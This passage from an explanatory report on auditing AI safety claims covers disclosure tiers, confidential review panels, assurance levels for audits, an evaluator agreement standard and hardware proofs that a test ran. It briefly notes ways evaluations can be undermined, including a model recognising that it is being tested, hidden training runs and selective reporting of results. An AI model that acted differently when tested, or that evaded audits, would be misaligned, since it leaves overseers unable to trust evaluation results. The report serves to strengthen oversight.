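| Public | Everyone | Anything the evidence supports |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors, with a public summary | A strong claim, with qualifications |
| Restricted | Nobody outside, but the authors explain why | Context only, not that a model is below a threshold or fit for release |

The developer in the hypothetical hacking example could use the controlled tier for its 40 tasks, but would fall into the restricted tier if it refused to show them even to a panel.

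Vishwarupe and colleagues also describe five common types of safety claim, with an invented example of each and the information that is typically missing.

| Type of claim | Example | What a reader needs | What is typically missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness test | The model refuses 94% of a set of harmful requests | The requests, grading method and model version | The requests, instructions to graders and reason for the threshold |
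| Improvement from training | Training on human feedback cuts toxic answers by 80% | The original model, training settings and test software | The reward model (which scores answers during training) and the software |
| Red-team summary | Outside testers found no added weapons risk above a threshold | The testers' protocol, the threshold and the scope of the test | The protocol and the reason for the threshold |
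| Control | The model refuses 99% of variants of a jailbreak | The jailbreaks, the principles used in training, the marking scheme and the checkpoint | The jailbreaks and the marking scheme |
| Overall risk | The model poses a low risk to critical infrastructure | The scope, method, scoring and testers' qualifications | A clear method and any testers from outside the company |

Authors could safely publish several of the missing items, including the reasons for thresholds and most marking schemes. The jailbreaks are better suited to the controlled tier. The system would be most useful if reviewers made authors separate the two kinds of item, rather than letting them withhold everything because one item is dangerous.

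A panel of five to seven people would spend 40 to 60 hours in total on each paper and publish a statement of 200 to 500 words. In an invented example, a panel accepts a claim about weapons risk but notes that the AI grader disagreed with people about 8 per cent of the time, that the test gave the model no software for acting as an agent, and that nobody checked whether the model recognised the test. Readers would learn of these weaknesses without seeing any of the test's 2,400 questions.

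A trial with at most five papers would take the panel 200 to 300 hours a year. That is about eight hours per member on each paper, which is probably enough to read the materials but not to rerun a demanding test. The panel would also need secure facilities, which a government institute or similar host would provide.

The main objection is that companies could avoid the system by publishing elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the legitimacy of peer review, and that a claim too secret to show even to a panel should count for less. But most of the claims that companies use to justify a release appear in system cards, which don't need a conference's approval. The proposal would affect those claims only if customers and regulators applied the same tiers.

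### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues classify audits rather than the claims being audited. Readers can use their four AI Assurance Levels to judge how much an auditor could have missed.

| Level | Length | Problems it could detect | Problems it could miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Dangers that standard tests reveal, and obvious failures of safeguards | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, and gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
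| AAL-2 | At least several months | Negligence, and selective reporting of good results | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Most concealment, including large hidden training runs | Tampering with the monitoring system or the chips | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

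AAL-2 is the first level at which auditors would rerun a sample of the company's own evaluations. For the hypothetical hacking claim, they could confirm the 12 solutions and look for tests the company ran but did not report. They would also check that the model they examined was the one customers used.

Brundage and colleagues stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Even AAL-1 could be expensive for a small developer, and they acknowledge that start-ups unable to afford an audit might not release their products.

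A more serious objection is that readers may mistake a level for a safety rating. An auditor working at AAL-2 could conclude with moderate confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. The conclusion can also go out of date within days if the company changes the product. Brundage and colleagues want certificates that lapse after such changes, and a public body to inspect the auditors. Without that body, an auditor could claim a higher level than its work deserved.

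### The AI Evaluator Forum's standard

The AI Evaluator Forum began in December 2025 with eight members, including METR, SecureBio, Transluce and RAND. Its standard, AEF-1, sets a baseline for agreements between developers and assessors. Under the standard, as Brundage and colleagues describe it, payment shouldn't depend on results, and assessors must disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a developer. Assessors should also be free to choose their own measures, elicitation methods and criteria for success.

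That last rule would have mattered for the invented hacking claim, because an assessor who could choose the method might have allowed ten attempts per task. Shared terms could also stop a developer from getting weaker terms by making assessors compete, since each would ask for the same minimum.

Disclosing a conflict and fixing a fee shouldn't cost an assessor much. The larger cost is the business it may lose by insisting on terms that a developer dislikes. The standard is voluntary, so a developer can look for an assessor who doesn't follow it.

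Gujarat's experience is a reason for caution about relying on formal rules. Before the trial, its auditors misreported on a large scale even though they had to renew their certificates every two years, couldn't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and risked losing their certificates for false reports. AEF-1's disclosures would help readers judge an assessor's incentives but wouldn't remove a conflict of interest.

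### Technical proof that a test took place

Cryptography and secure hardware could replace some of the trust that all these arrangements require. For the invented hacking test, a hardware proof might work like this:

1. The developer computes a digital fingerprint of the checkpoint, a short code that would change if anyone altered the weights.
2. The assessor does the same for the tasks, harness and grader.
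3. Both load their material, encrypted, into a secure enclave, a sealed area of a chip that its operator can't look inside.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases only the score and the fingerprints, with a digital signature from the chip.
5. Anyone can check the signature using a key that the chip's manufacturer has published.

The developer never sees the questions and the assessor never sees the weights, which addresses concerns that the developer will train on the questions and that the model will be stolen. The public also gets good evidence that a particular checkpoint solved 12 of a particular set of 40 tasks.

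A zero-knowledge proof, a purely cryptographic method, could show that a computation produced a stated result without revealing the model's weights or relying on a secure chip. Producing the proof takes far more computing than the original calculation, so it is currently impractical for long tests of frontier models.

Secure enclaves are closer to practical use. Brundage and colleagues report that the non-profit OpenMined has tried its PySyft software with Anthropic and AISI in enclaves on Nvidia's H100 chips, but only with small systems that weren't in commercial use. A realistic hacking test would be harder, because the simulated network would also have to run inside the protected system or supply its own proof. There is no reliable price for a proof at that scale. The nearest guide is Brundage and colleagues' estimate of several million dollars a year for AAL-3 and AAL-4, which would use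 related technology.

Users of an enclave have to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has tampered with the hardware. AAL-4 would include destroying some chips to look for tampering. A developer could also run 20 tests with verifiable results and publish only the best result, unless the system kept a public log of every run.

The main objection is that many disputes are about something the proof doesn't cover. It would confirm the hypothetical model's 12 solutions, but not the conclusion the developer drew from them.
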